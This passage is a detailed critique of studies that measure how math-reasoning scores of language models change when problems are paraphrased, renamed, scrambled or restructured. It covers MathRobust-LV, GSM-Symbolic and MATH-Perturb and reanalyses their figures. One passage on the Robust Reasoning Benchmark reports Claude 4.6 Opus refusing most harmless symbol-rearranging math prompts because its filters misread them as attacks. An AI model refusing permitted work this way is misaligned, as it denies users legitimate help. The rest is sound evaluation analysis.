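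However, some of the drops in success rate came from faulty paraphrases. The paper gives four examples, and two leave out part of the original problem. In one, Howie buys 2 cupcakes each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates, which makes 54. The paraphrase omits the 2, and the model's most common answer becomes 27. The second problem asks about the primes in one row of Pascal's triangle, but its paraphrase doesn't mention a row. The other two paraphrases, about cyclists and hat pins, keep the original meaning, and the success rate still falls by 45 and 55 points.

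The same team turned this instability into a method for solving problems. On a sample of 300 GSM8K problems, the most common of 40 answers to the seed was right 76.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 72.2% when all 40 attempts used a single paraphrase, but rose to 79.3% when the attempts were spread over eight paraphrases. Zhou and colleagues explain that good paraphrases concentrate the model's answers on the right one, so they influence the vote more than poor paraphrases, which mostly scatter the answers.

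Newer experiments also find mixed effects. *RePro*, by a different team (Zhou and colleagues), compared models' accuracy on MATH problems and on rewritten versions whose answers had passed a formal proof check. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 10.5 on the third. Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy on every level, by up to 15.1 points. Some other models improved, often because the rewriting had clarified a condition or made a diagram less important.

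The size of the drop barely correlated with how much the text or the numbers had changed. If unfamiliar wording were the main cause, heavier rewriting should have caused larger drops. Memorization could fit this pattern better, since even a small change may stop a model from recalling a solution. The drops did correlate weakly with the complexity of the solutions and proofs, so some of the rewritten problems may have been harder.

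*Magenta* (2026) includes a test of paraphrased problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult American competition for high-school students. DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased each problem, and a second AI system checked that the meaning was the same. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B, which are drops of one and three problems out of 30. When the models used Magenta, a system that checks their reasoning in Lean, both solved every problem in both versions.

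Results can also depend on the kind of paraphrase. In *FormInv* (2026), which restates theorems in equivalent ways, GPT-4o did better than Claude on one type of restatement and worse on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86%, but its answers were consistent across all versions for only half of the theorems. Consistency across all versions is a strict standard. If each answer had an independent 86% chance of being right, a model would get five right answers in a row for only 47% of theorems.

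### Searching for rewordings that fail

Hou and colleagues searched for rewordings that each model would get wrong. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (2021), had done this for older programs by paraphrasing one sentence at a time and trying combinations until the answer changed. Hou and colleagues' system, MaSTer, lets a language model freely rewrite any seed that the target model has solved. If the target also solves the new version, or the judge finds that the meaning has changed, the rewriter uses the judge's feedback to try again. Five conversations run in parallel with up to three rounds each, so a seed can have up to 15 rewordings, and it counts as lost if the target fails on any one of them.

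One search began with a problem about Marie, who spends $50 on a chicken meal, milk, apples and some boxes of pizza. The first version only reordered and rephrased the facts, and the model solved it. The judge rejected the second version because it added water and a discount, which changed the problem. In the third, Marie picks up three bottles of water but returns them before paying, and the question says to ignore them. The correct answer was still two boxes, but the model included the price of the water and got it wrong. The failure came from an added irrelevant detail rather than from rewording the original facts.

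The search produces very high failure rates. As checks, Hou and colleagues also had the target attempt the unchanged seed repeatedly and retry each failed variant five times.

| Model and benchmark | Solved seeds lost in the search (%) | Solved seeds lost by repeating the same text (%) | Accuracy when retrying failed variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 94.0 | 68.0 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
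| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 61.7 | 39.3 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 46.5 |

Repetition alone therefore accounts for much of the failure rate. The comparison is rough, because the models chose the most likely next word in the search but chose with some randomness in the two checks. Hou and colleagues take the retries as evidence of reproducible weaknesses. They are partly right, since the models had solved all of these seeds but missed about half of the attempts at the variants. But a model can understand a variant that it solves half the time.

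Even without chance errors, the search would not reveal how often an ordinary rewording fails. If each rewording has an independent probability p of failing, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 5% and k = 15, this is about 54%. The search would also lose 54% of the seeds if every rewording of those seeds failed and every rewording of the others succeeded. A single ordinary rewording would then fail 54% of the time instead of 5%, but the search result would be the same.

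The result also depends on how long the search continues. Raising the limit from 15 rewordings to 50 increased the share of seeds lost by Llama-3-8B from 64% to 88%. The rewordings are also not a random sample, because the rewriter is told to cause mistakes and learns from each failed attempt. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, researchers would have to choose the rewordings before seeing any of the model's answers and count every result.

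Counting only the worst result has a similar effect without any search. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) classifies problems by a model's largest accuracy drop across seven kinds of change, including rephrasing, renaming and changing the domain. If a model loses 30 points under one kind of change and none under the other six, the problem counts as not robustly solved, although the average drop is only about 4 points.

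A search is still useful for finding weaknesses and for comparing models under the same conditions. Larger models did better on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-72B failed on variants of 27% of the seed problems it had solved. On AIME 2025, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and judge, Qwen3-235B-Thinking failed on variants of 6 of the 26 problems it had solved, and Qwen3-32B failed on variants of 9 of its 15. Many failures were specific to one model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed only 18% of the time on the variants that Llama-3.2-1B got wrong.

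### Scrambling the text instead of rewriting it

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, from April 2026, changes how problems appear on the page without rewriting their sentences. It applies 13 fixed rules to the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. Three rules replace or wrap words, such as by putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Three mix the problem with another one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. Three reverse the order of sentences, words or letters, and four arrange the letters in a grid, such as in a snake pattern that runs left to right and then back. For every rule except "not not", the prompt explains how to undo the change, and the model has to restore the text before solving the problem.

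The frontier models of early 2026 mostly did well. Averaged over the 13 rules, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. The paper suggests that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attacks. Refusals count as wrong answers, so this figure is a poor measure of Claude's mathematical ability.

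Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Scores fell by an average of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. These models handled replaced words fairly well but often failed when a rule split words into separate letters. Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, so splitting a word into letters gives them very different input. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-30B scored 16% with the horizontal snake and about 1% with a vertical one, while Gemini scored 99% and 65%. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote about 27,000 tokens per problem on average and solved none.

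These failures don't show that a model relies on familiar wording, because a model that unscrambles the text recovers the original problem word for word, including any phrases that might trigger a memorized solution. Full rewriting replaces the original sentences but keeps the text easy to read, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Asking the models only to restore the scrambled text would show how many of the failures happened before the mathematics began.

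## Full rewriting with changed variables

Full rewriting with changed variables replaces the story, the sentences and the variable names together. Teachers often make all these changes when they write a new version of an exam question, so this type of rewording is probably the closest to what a model would be given in a classroom.

Full rewriting with changed variables is the broadest of the four tests, because trouble with any one of the changes can lower the score. That also makes it the least specific. If a model solves the baker's problem but misses the gardener's problem with n in place of x, the cause could be the tulips, the new sentences, the n, or a combination of changes that would be harmless separately.

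### What a comparison of the families could isolate

Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving a model all four families on the same seeds. The scores in this table are invented.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed problem | 90 | | |
| Variable substitution | 88 | Seed problem | Renaming in the original sentences: 2 points |
| Context substitution | 87 | Seed problem | A new story: 3 points |
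| Full rewriting with fixed variables | 82 | Context substitution | New sentences: 5 points |
| Full rewriting with changed variables | 80 | Full rewriting with fixed variables | Renaming in the new sentences: 2 points |

The total drop of 10 points then divides into 3 for the story, 5 for the sentences and 2 for the letter.

This only works if the compared versions differ in one respect. The librarian's problem and the gardener's problem are unsuitable because both the story and the sentences differ. A suitable version to compare with the librarian's problem keeps the story about books: "There were 40 books on a cart. After a librarian had filled 4 shelves equally, 12 were still on it. If x is the number of books on each shelf, what is x?"

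The effects also may not add up. Renaming might lower the score by 2 points in the original sentences but by 6 in the new ones, perhaps because a model that has lost the familiar phrasing relies more on the familiar x. Renaming would then have no single effect, and a researcher would need the full set of versions, not just the last one, to see this.

*MGSM-Pro* varies names and numbers separately, and found that new names lowered models' scores only a little while new numbers lowered them a lot. A test that changed both at once would have produced one large drop, with no way to tell which change caused it.

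Results from different studies are a poor basis for comparing these types of rewording, because the studies used different models, problems and grading. Hao and colleagues measured an average drop of 3.2 points when they replaced variable names with random strings, and Karim and colleagues measured a drop of about 2 points for new cultural settings. In *MathRobust-LV*, which changes names, story and sentences together, the average drop is 2.5 points. This is smaller than the drop for variable names alone, but random strings are much stranger than an ordinary variable name such as y.

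### The trial on one problem

Kirtane and colleagues compared the families only in their small trial with the problem about Denali and Nate. The table shows totals for the 80 attempts at each version, five by each of the 16 models.

| Version | Story | Correct attempts out of 80 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed problem | Dog walkers | 45 | 56 |
| Variable substitution | Dog walkers | 37 | 46 |
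| Context substitution | Library | 32 | 40 |
| Full rewriting with fixed variables | Farmers | 21 | 26 |
| Full rewriting with changed variables | Book collectors | 5 | 6 |

The team chose the last family for the large test because the best models did worst on it and because it combines the other three changes. With only one text per family, the trial cannot separate the effect of a family from the peculiarities of its text, so the steady fall in the numbers from top to bottom doesn't establish that each further change does more damage. Running each model five times doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same texts.

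Neither full rewriting has the same answer as the seed problem if read literally. GPT-4o and o1-mini solved the dog and library versions in every attempt, but in ten attempts each at the farmers and collectors versions, they got only one correct answer between them. This drop would be expected if the models read the flawed texts literally. Llama 3.1-70B, however, solved the farmers version all five times and the original only twice.

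Picking the family with the lowest score did not necessarily inflate the later results, since the large test used newly written variants of many problems. But the large test ran only this family, so nobody can tell how much of the drops in score came from changing the letters, the stories or the sentences. Using one variant from each of the four families for each of the 130 seeds would have allowed a comparison with the same number of texts, 520.

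### How the team built the benchmark

The benchmark has 65 seed problems from MATH and 65 from past competitions. Claude Sonnet wrote two variants of every seed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two more. Kirtane and colleagues gave the models each seed, its answer and four examples of earlier problems with their variations, then corrected some of the variants by hand.

The 34 models had to box their final answers, as is usual for MATH. If the format was wrong, the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for the answer in the text. The team limited the 29 open models to 14,000 tokens per response and sampled their responses with some randomness.

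The paper also tests Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two models that wrote the variants. Either might do better on its own wording, but the paper pools the variants from both, so the results can't show this. It reports only totals, not how many of a seed's four variants each model missed. If a model solves a seed but misses all four variants, the new wordings probably share something that causes the errors, or the model solved the seed by luck. If it misses only one, the cause may be that variant's text or chance.

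### Results for 34 models

Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models and rose for 6. The table shows ten of the models, with separate drops for the two halves of the benchmark. The averages and the separate drops come from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Seeds solved (%) | Drop, all problems | Drop, MATH | Drop, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.36 | 11.52 | 5.34 | 17.70 |
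| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.44 | 9.59 | 8.03 | 11.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.28 | 5.17 | 0.71 | 9.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.62 | 3.46 | 1.53 | 5.39 |
| Claude Opus | 75.38 | 3.27 | 0.41 | 6.13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 73.85 | 3.27 | 0.39 | 6.15 |
| GPT-5 | 97.69 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.13 | −0.21 | 1.54 | −1.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.62 | −1.80 | 0.24 | −3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.39 | −2.83 | −12.14 | 6.47 |
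| Average of all 34 | 72.73 | 2.49 | 1.45 | 3.54 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 2 to 11 points for the drops, but this excludes nearly half of the models, since fifteen either improved or lost less than 2 points. Only two models lost more than 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 0.21 points amounts to about one more variant solved correctly.

Some of the gains are also puzzling. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 12 points on the MATH problems but lost 6 on the others. The team rightly warns that a gain from a low starting score is no sign of robustness, since a model that solves only a fifth of the seeds can improve on far more problems than it can get worse on.

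Before any rewording, the models solved an average of 86.9% of the MATH seeds but only 58.6% of the competition seeds. The gap was wider for some models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 86% of the MATH seeds and 32% of the competition seeds. Kirtane and colleagues suggest that the competition problems have more varied language and structure. A simpler explanation is that they are harder. The team took problems of levels 4 and 5 from both sources, but the two scales differ. In MATH, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain, level 5 means the hardest problems within a subject, even an easy subject such as prealgebra. The competition problems follow the scale in AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, which runs from 1 to 10 across all competitions. Level 4 on that scale includes the last five questions of the AMC 12, an American high-school contest, and the middle questions of the AIME.

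The two sets also differ in subject. Algebra makes up 49.2% of the MATH seeds but only 1.6% of the competition seeds, most of which are about counting and probability. The gap between the two sets is therefore weak evidence about the effect of language.

The drops themselves better indicate the effect of rewording, and they are more than twice as large on the competition problems. One possible reason is that a model may solve a hard problem only some of the time, so a small disturbance is more likely to change the result. Another is that a new story can easily disturb a counting problem. Testing equally hard algebra and counting problems would help separate these explanations.

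### An earlier test with different results

Khanna and colleagues had earlier tested this family on 90 MATH problems, with one variant of each. The 17 models that appear in both tests dropped by an average of 7.8 points in the earlier test and 1.2 points on the MATH half of *MathRobust-LV*.

Some models ranked very differently in the two tests. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning had the two largest drops in the earlier test, at 13.33 points each, which for Qwen3-8B was a net loss of 12 problems. The later paper names Qwen3-8B as the model that best combines robustness with high accuracy on the variants. Phi-4-reasoning's drop in the later test was 3.08 points.

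Chance could account for some of these reversals. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each and found that scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, and varied most on sets of 30 or 40 problems. Scores vary less on larger sets, but one run on 90 problems is still a rough measure.

But chance can't easily explain why the average for 17 models fell from 7.8 to 1.2, because lucky and unlucky runs should largely cancel out. The texts or the settings must have changed. The earlier set may have contained more faulty variants. Seven in 90 would produce a drop of about the right size for a strong model, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a net loss of only one problem, so faulty texts probably aren't the whole explanation. Khanna and colleagues also describe their method as "hybrid reasoning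 generation", which they say gives lower scores than forcing a model to reason at length before each answer. The results of these two tests, from the same family and by overlapping teams, differ by more than most of the drops in the later paper, so neither gives a dependable ranking of models by robustness.

### The lottery problem

The paper gives one worked example of a flip, the lottery problem about logarithms from the 2000 AMC 12 (question 23). A professor picks six different integers from 1 to 46 whose base-ten logarithms add up to an integer, and the six winning numbers have the same property. The task is to find the probability that the professor holds the winning ticket.

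Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers, so the product of the six numbers must be a power of 10. Each number on the ticket can therefore have only 2 and 5 as prime factors, which leaves eleven candidates: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 32 and 40. A power of 10 also has equally many factors of 2 and 5, so the solution in *2000 AMC 12 Problem 23* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) records how many more 2s than 5s each candidate has in its prime factorization.

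| Surplus of 2s over 5s | Numbers |
|---|---|
| −2 | 25 |
| −1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1, 10 |
| 1 | 2, 20 |
| 2 | 4, 40 |
| 3 or more | 8, 16, 32 |

The six surpluses must add up to 0. Only 25 and 5 have negative surpluses, and a ticket needs both, because with only one of them the other five surpluses would add up to too much. Together they contribute −3, so the remaining four numbers must contribute 3. They can only be 1 and 10, one of 2 and 20, and one of 4 and 40. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 tickets. The professor's ticket and the winning ticket are both among these four, so the probability that they match is 1/4.

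Random Math's *Problem 23* confirms the count with a different method, sorting the tickets by their product. One ticket has a product of 10,000, two have 100,000 and one has 1,000,000.

In the variant, Qwen3-4B found the right eleven candidates but only two of the four tickets, so it answered 1/2. A solver could get two tickets by considering only the product 100,000, or by using 4 and forgetting 40. The paper does not report which two it found.

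Kirtane and colleagues call the differences between the texts cosmetic and present the wrong answer as a failure to reason stably. But besides renaming Professor Gamble as Dr. Chen, the variant adds a formula for the sum of the logarithms, which puts six letters into a problem that had none. Strictly, the seed doesn't meet the team's requirement that a problem have a variable to rename, and the variant adds notation instead of replacing it, as variants in this family are supposed to. It also isn't clear that the variant is harder. Its formula gives part of the translation from words to mathematics, and its last sentence states that both tickets satisfy the condition, while readers of the seed have to apply the condition themselves.

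A single flip is weak evidence. Qwen3-4B missed 28% of the competition seeds in their original wording. If it has a 70% chance of solving the lottery problem in any wording, it will miss at least one of four variants 76% of the time. Examples like this one would therefore be easy to find even if wording had no effect. Twenty attempts at each text would show whether this variant is harder for the model.

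### Does size make models more robust?

Kirtane and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate and more robust, with diminishing returns beyond about 32 billion parameters. Accuracy does rise with size, though unevenly. It is less clear that robustness does, judging by the drops in accuracy for four series of open models.

| Series | Up to 2B | 4B | 7B–8B | 14B–15B | 30B–33B | 70B |
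|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron | 11.52 | | 0.94 | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.59 | | 5.96 | | 1.13 | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | | | 0.31 | | | 1.52 |
| Qwen3 | −3.16 and 2.23 | 5.17 | −1.80 | 1.71 | 1.10 and 4.40 | |
| Average of all 29 open models | 4.71 | 3.22 | 1.46 | 1.70 | 2.43 | 1.52 |

OpenMath-Nemotron and the distilled Qwen models fit the claim well. Qwen3, the series with the most sizes, shows no trend. Its smallest model gained 3.16 points while its 32B model lost 4.40.

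The averages fall from 4.71 points for the smallest models to 1.46 for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then stop falling. The smallest group's average is high because of two of its five models, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Without them, it is 0.81. The paper's abstract calls the drops "severe for smaller models (9-11%)", but only those two models have drops in that range.

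A fairer test of size would use the loss rate, but the paper's totals don't show which seeds each model solved.

### Do "thinking" models drop more?

Kirtane and colleagues report that Qwen's "Thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, generally drop more than their non-thinking counterparts. Only one of the two such pairs in the table fits this pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 1.10 points and its Thinking version lost 5.14, but Qwen3-4B lost 5.17 and its Thinking version lost 2.77.

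The counterparts also have a thinking mode. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 80.4% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 32.8% without. Kirtane and colleagues do not say which mode they used, but the model solved 75% of their competition seeds, so it was probably in thinking mode. If so, these pairs compare an older thinking model with a newer one.

Microsoft's Phi models allow a cleaner comparison between standard and reasoning versions. After rewording, Phi-4 gained 0.30 points, while Phi-4-reasoning lost 3.08. The smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct gained 1.90, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning lost 6.13. Training a model to reason at length may make its results more sensitive to wording, but the reasoning versions also started with much higher scores, which left more room for a drop. Phi-4-reasoning solved 82% of the seeds, compared with 48% for Phi-4. It still solved 78% of the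 problems after rewording, so it remains a much better choice for a teacher.

### Answers cut short at 14,000 tokens

The 14,000-token limit may have cut off some of the longer reasoning. A model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point.

Other tests suggest that this happens often on hard problems. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the length of four Qwen3 models' reasoning on the AIME 2024 problems. The averages ranged from 13,462 tokens for the 14B model to 16,905 for the 1.7B model, and the 4B model hit the 32,768-token limit on 6 of the 30 problems. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that turning on thinking lowered Qwen3's accuracy on three of six datasets, mostly because the models hit the token limit before answering. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models,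 allowed 81,920 tokens when it tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking on reasoning tasks.

*Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) shows how much a token limit can lower a model's score. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 42.6% on AIME 2025, and 55.7% of its responses were cut off. With a limit four times as high, it scored 68.5%, and only 1.2% were cut off. Almost half of the responses cut off at the lower limit would thus have ended in a correct answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity in DeepScaleR-1.5B and two distilled DeepSeek models, all of which are in *MathRobust-LV*. The AIME is harder than most of the problems in *MathRobust-LV*, so the effect on its MATH half should be smaller.

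The limit applied to both seeds and variants, so it can produce a drop only if the variants lead to longer responses. This could happen if unfamiliar or wordier text makes a model check its reading more often. Suppose a model can solve every problem, but the limit cuts off 10% of its answers to seeds and 15% of its answers to variants. Its accuracy would be 5 points lower on the variants only because its responses to them were longer.

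Some results fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved fewer competition seeds than the older Qwen3-4B, 62% against 72%, which would be odd unless something was limiting its score. The larger Thinking model solved as many competition seeds as its older counterpart but fewer of the variants, 69% against 73%. The three open models that don't produce long reasoning, Phi-4, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all scored higher on the variants than on the seeds, although their low seed scores could also explain this.

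The limit probably isn't the whole explanation. Kirtane and colleagues state it only for the open models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Claude models also lost more than 3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer responses are more often wrong even when the model finishes them, so some of the interrupted answers would have been wrong anyway. The team could spend a few minutes counting how many saved responses ended at the limit, separately for seeds and variants. Rerunning those with a higher limit could then settle much of the question.

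## Changes that also change the answer

Beyond rewording, researchers test models by changing a problem's numbers, altering its structure or adding an irrelevant clause. New numbers and new structures normally change the correct answer. An irrelevant clause isn't meant to change the answer, but it can do so by accident. The table applies each kind of change to the baker's problem, where the task is always to find x.

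| Change | Text | Answer | What it tests | What else can cause errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | A baker has 44 rolls. She fills 4 bags with x rolls each and has 12 rolls left. | 8 | Whether the model calculates with the numbers in the text | Harder arithmetic |
| Altered structure | A baker has 40 rolls. She fills x bags with x rolls each and has 4 rolls left. | 6 | Whether the model picks a method that fits | A harder problem |
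| Irrelevant clause | A baker has 40 rolls, 4 of them slightly burnt. She fills 4 bags with x rolls each and has 12 rolls left. | 7 | Whether the model ignores facts it doesn't need | An ambiguous clause |

### New numbers

The best-known test with new numbers is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. A template for the baker's problem would have N rolls, b bags and r rolls left over, a range for each number, and the condition that N − r is a multiple of b, so that x is a whole number. A program filled each template with 50 different combinations of names and numbers, which made 5,000 problems. The team split these into 50 sets, each with one problem from every template, so each model got 50 scores instead of one.

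Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. When only the names changed, a model's score on the seeds was usually near the middle of its 50 scores. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them more widely, and changing both lowered them further. With both changed, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to an average of 82.1%, while GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%. They concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions of a later re-analysis.

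Contamination could produce this pattern. A model that has memorized the answer 7 can still use it when the baker gets a new name, but not when she has 44 rolls. Harder arithmetic could also produce it. To limit this effect, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the old ones, and found that two of the models made almost no mistakes when adding numbers of up to four digits. But the new problems had somewhat more three-digit answers, and rare errors add up over several steps. A model that gets each operation right 99% of the time will get six in a row right only 94% of the time. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) separated calculation errors from reasoning errors on problems with new numbers, and found that models often failed in the arithmetic.

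*Reasoning, Code, or Both* (Kutakh, May 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of Apple's problems, each a seed and a variant with new names and numbers. The model solved 97.9% of the seeds and 96.6% of the variants, a drop of only 1.3 points. In 18 pairs it solved the seed but not the variant, and in 5 it solved the variant but not the seed. Arithmetic is probably not the main cause, because the drop was 1.7 points when the model wrote a program and a computer did the calculation.

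Ambiguous wording may be part of the cause. In one problem, Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he bought or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, so the total is either 200 or 240. When Claude wrote programs, it solved the seed almost every time but failed 9 of the 11 variants, possibly because it had memorized which reading the seed's answer requires.

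*MGSM-Pro* found much larger drops. It has 225 templates in nine languages, from English to Twi, and the researchers tested five versions of each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | English: seeds | English: new names | English: new numbers | All nine: seeds | All nine: new names | All nine: new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 91.6 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
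| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 95.5 | 80.7 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.9 | 97.2 | 93.9 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 74.1 |

Faulty templates probably don't explain the whole drop, because GPT-OSS 120B solved 93.9% of the English problems with new numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 16.6 points on them. But the paper doesn't state how large the new numbers are, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from harder arithmetic. Of the 12 models tested, Gemini had the best average on the seeds but came fourth when both names and numbers changed.

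### Extra steps and new methods

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems longer by adding clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $6 + $25 = $31. An added clause lowers the rate to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the total $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24. Another clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the answer becomes $18. The table shows percent accuracy on such problems.

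| Model | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy falls faster than the number of steps rises, and take this as a sign of pattern matching. But one clause can add several steps, as they acknowledge. The first added clause in the phone problem raises the number of operations from four to seven. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on the longer problem, whether or not it is matching patterns. o1-preview, the strongest model in the table, did no worse on the longer problems.

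Another way to alter a problem's structure is to make the original solution method fail. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still works on the simple version, which often just has new numbers. The hard version differs by only a few words, but the original method no longer works. The answer changes in both versions.

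In one seed problem, three people chosen at random from ten at a round table give a presentation, and the question is how likely they are to sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 sit together, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. The hard version puts the presenters in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. Only a third of the orders put the middle person second, so the probability falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the original one and answered 1/12.

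| Model | Seeds solved (%) | Simple versions solved (%) | Hard versions solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The hard versions deliberately require harder mathematics, so the large drops on them don't by themselves show that a model reused the old method. The wrong answers are better evidence. o1-mini gave the seed's answer in 9 of its 60 failures on the hard versions and in none of its 14 failures on the simple versions. Huang and colleagues read 20 failures from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorization, by which they mostly mean carrying over old methods or assumptions that don't fit the new problem.

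This suggests memorization, but a person who had never seen the round-table problem could also overlook the order and answer 1/12. The team found only one case in which a model's full response repeated its response to the seed problem, so the models were not simply repeating memorized solutions.

The researchers also showed each model the seed and its solution before the hard version. With this help, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had missed before, but missed 24 it had solved. The researchers think the example misled the model on the problems it newly missed. This is plausible, but some of the switching in both directions would also happen if the model simply retried the same problems.

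### Kernel rewrites

A kernel rewrite keeps a problem's method but replaces its setting, numbers and answer, which is the reverse of a hard change in *MATH-Perturb*. The "kernel" is the proof plan, the sequence of general steps that solves the problem. Hao and colleagues made a kernel rewrite of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems whose variables they also renamed. For the baker's problem, the plan is to subtract what is left from the total and divide by the number of equal parts. The same plan works if a pump removes x litres a minute from a tank holding 90 litres and leaves 30 litres after 6 minutes, so x = (90 − 30)/6 = 10.

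In a trial on a problem from the MATH dataset, new numbers changed the answer from 9 to 6. The seed problem asks for the smallest positive whole number n for which 617n and 943n leave the same remainder when divided by 18. Their difference, 326n, must be a multiple of 18. Since 326 is 2 more than a multiple of 18, 2n must also be a multiple of 18, so n = 9. The rewrite replaces 617, 943 and 18 with 73, 293 and 24. The difference is now 220n, and 220 is 4 more than a multiple of 24, so 4n must be a multiple of 24 and n = 6.

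To produce such rewrites, o3 breaks the official solution into steps and labels each with a general method, such as "move terms". It then changes one of the starting objects, carries the change through the proof, and writes a question that fits the new result.

Accuracy drops by an average of 10.0 points across the 18 models, compared with 3.2 for renaming with random strings, the most damaging type of name. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.9 points, Grok 4 lost 14.6 and o3 lost 12.9. (The paper gives a median of 10.3, but the median of the drops it lists is about 12.) Chance can't explain the drops, since in three runs on 87 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 35 to 38 of the seeds but only 15 to 19 of the rewrites.

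Hao and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is applying a plan in a new setting, but many of the rewritten problems are also harder than the originals. For example, the rewrite of the 1938 buoy problem has one cone instead of two and leaves the surface between the parts unpainted. The plan is the same, but the best ratio of height to radius changes from 2√5/5 to the root of a cubic equation, about 1.552.

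To control for difficulty, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared every seed with its rewrite without seeing any model's results. It judged 537 pairs equally difficult, 487 rewrites harder and 27 easier. On the 537 equal pairs, average accuracy fell 3.43 points, from 21.49% to 18.06%. Renaming caused drops of up to 2.03 points on the same problems, so most of the gap between the two kinds of change disappears. The drop on the remaining pairs must have been about 17 points.

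The models had solved fewer of the 537 seeds to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall. As a share of the seeds solved, the loss was 16% on these pairs and 35% overall, which is still a big difference. Seventeen of the 18 models lost accuracy on the equal pairs, so the new setting may well have a real effect. But the judge could have missed smaller differences in difficulty, and 3.43 points is a better estimate of the new setting's effect than 10.

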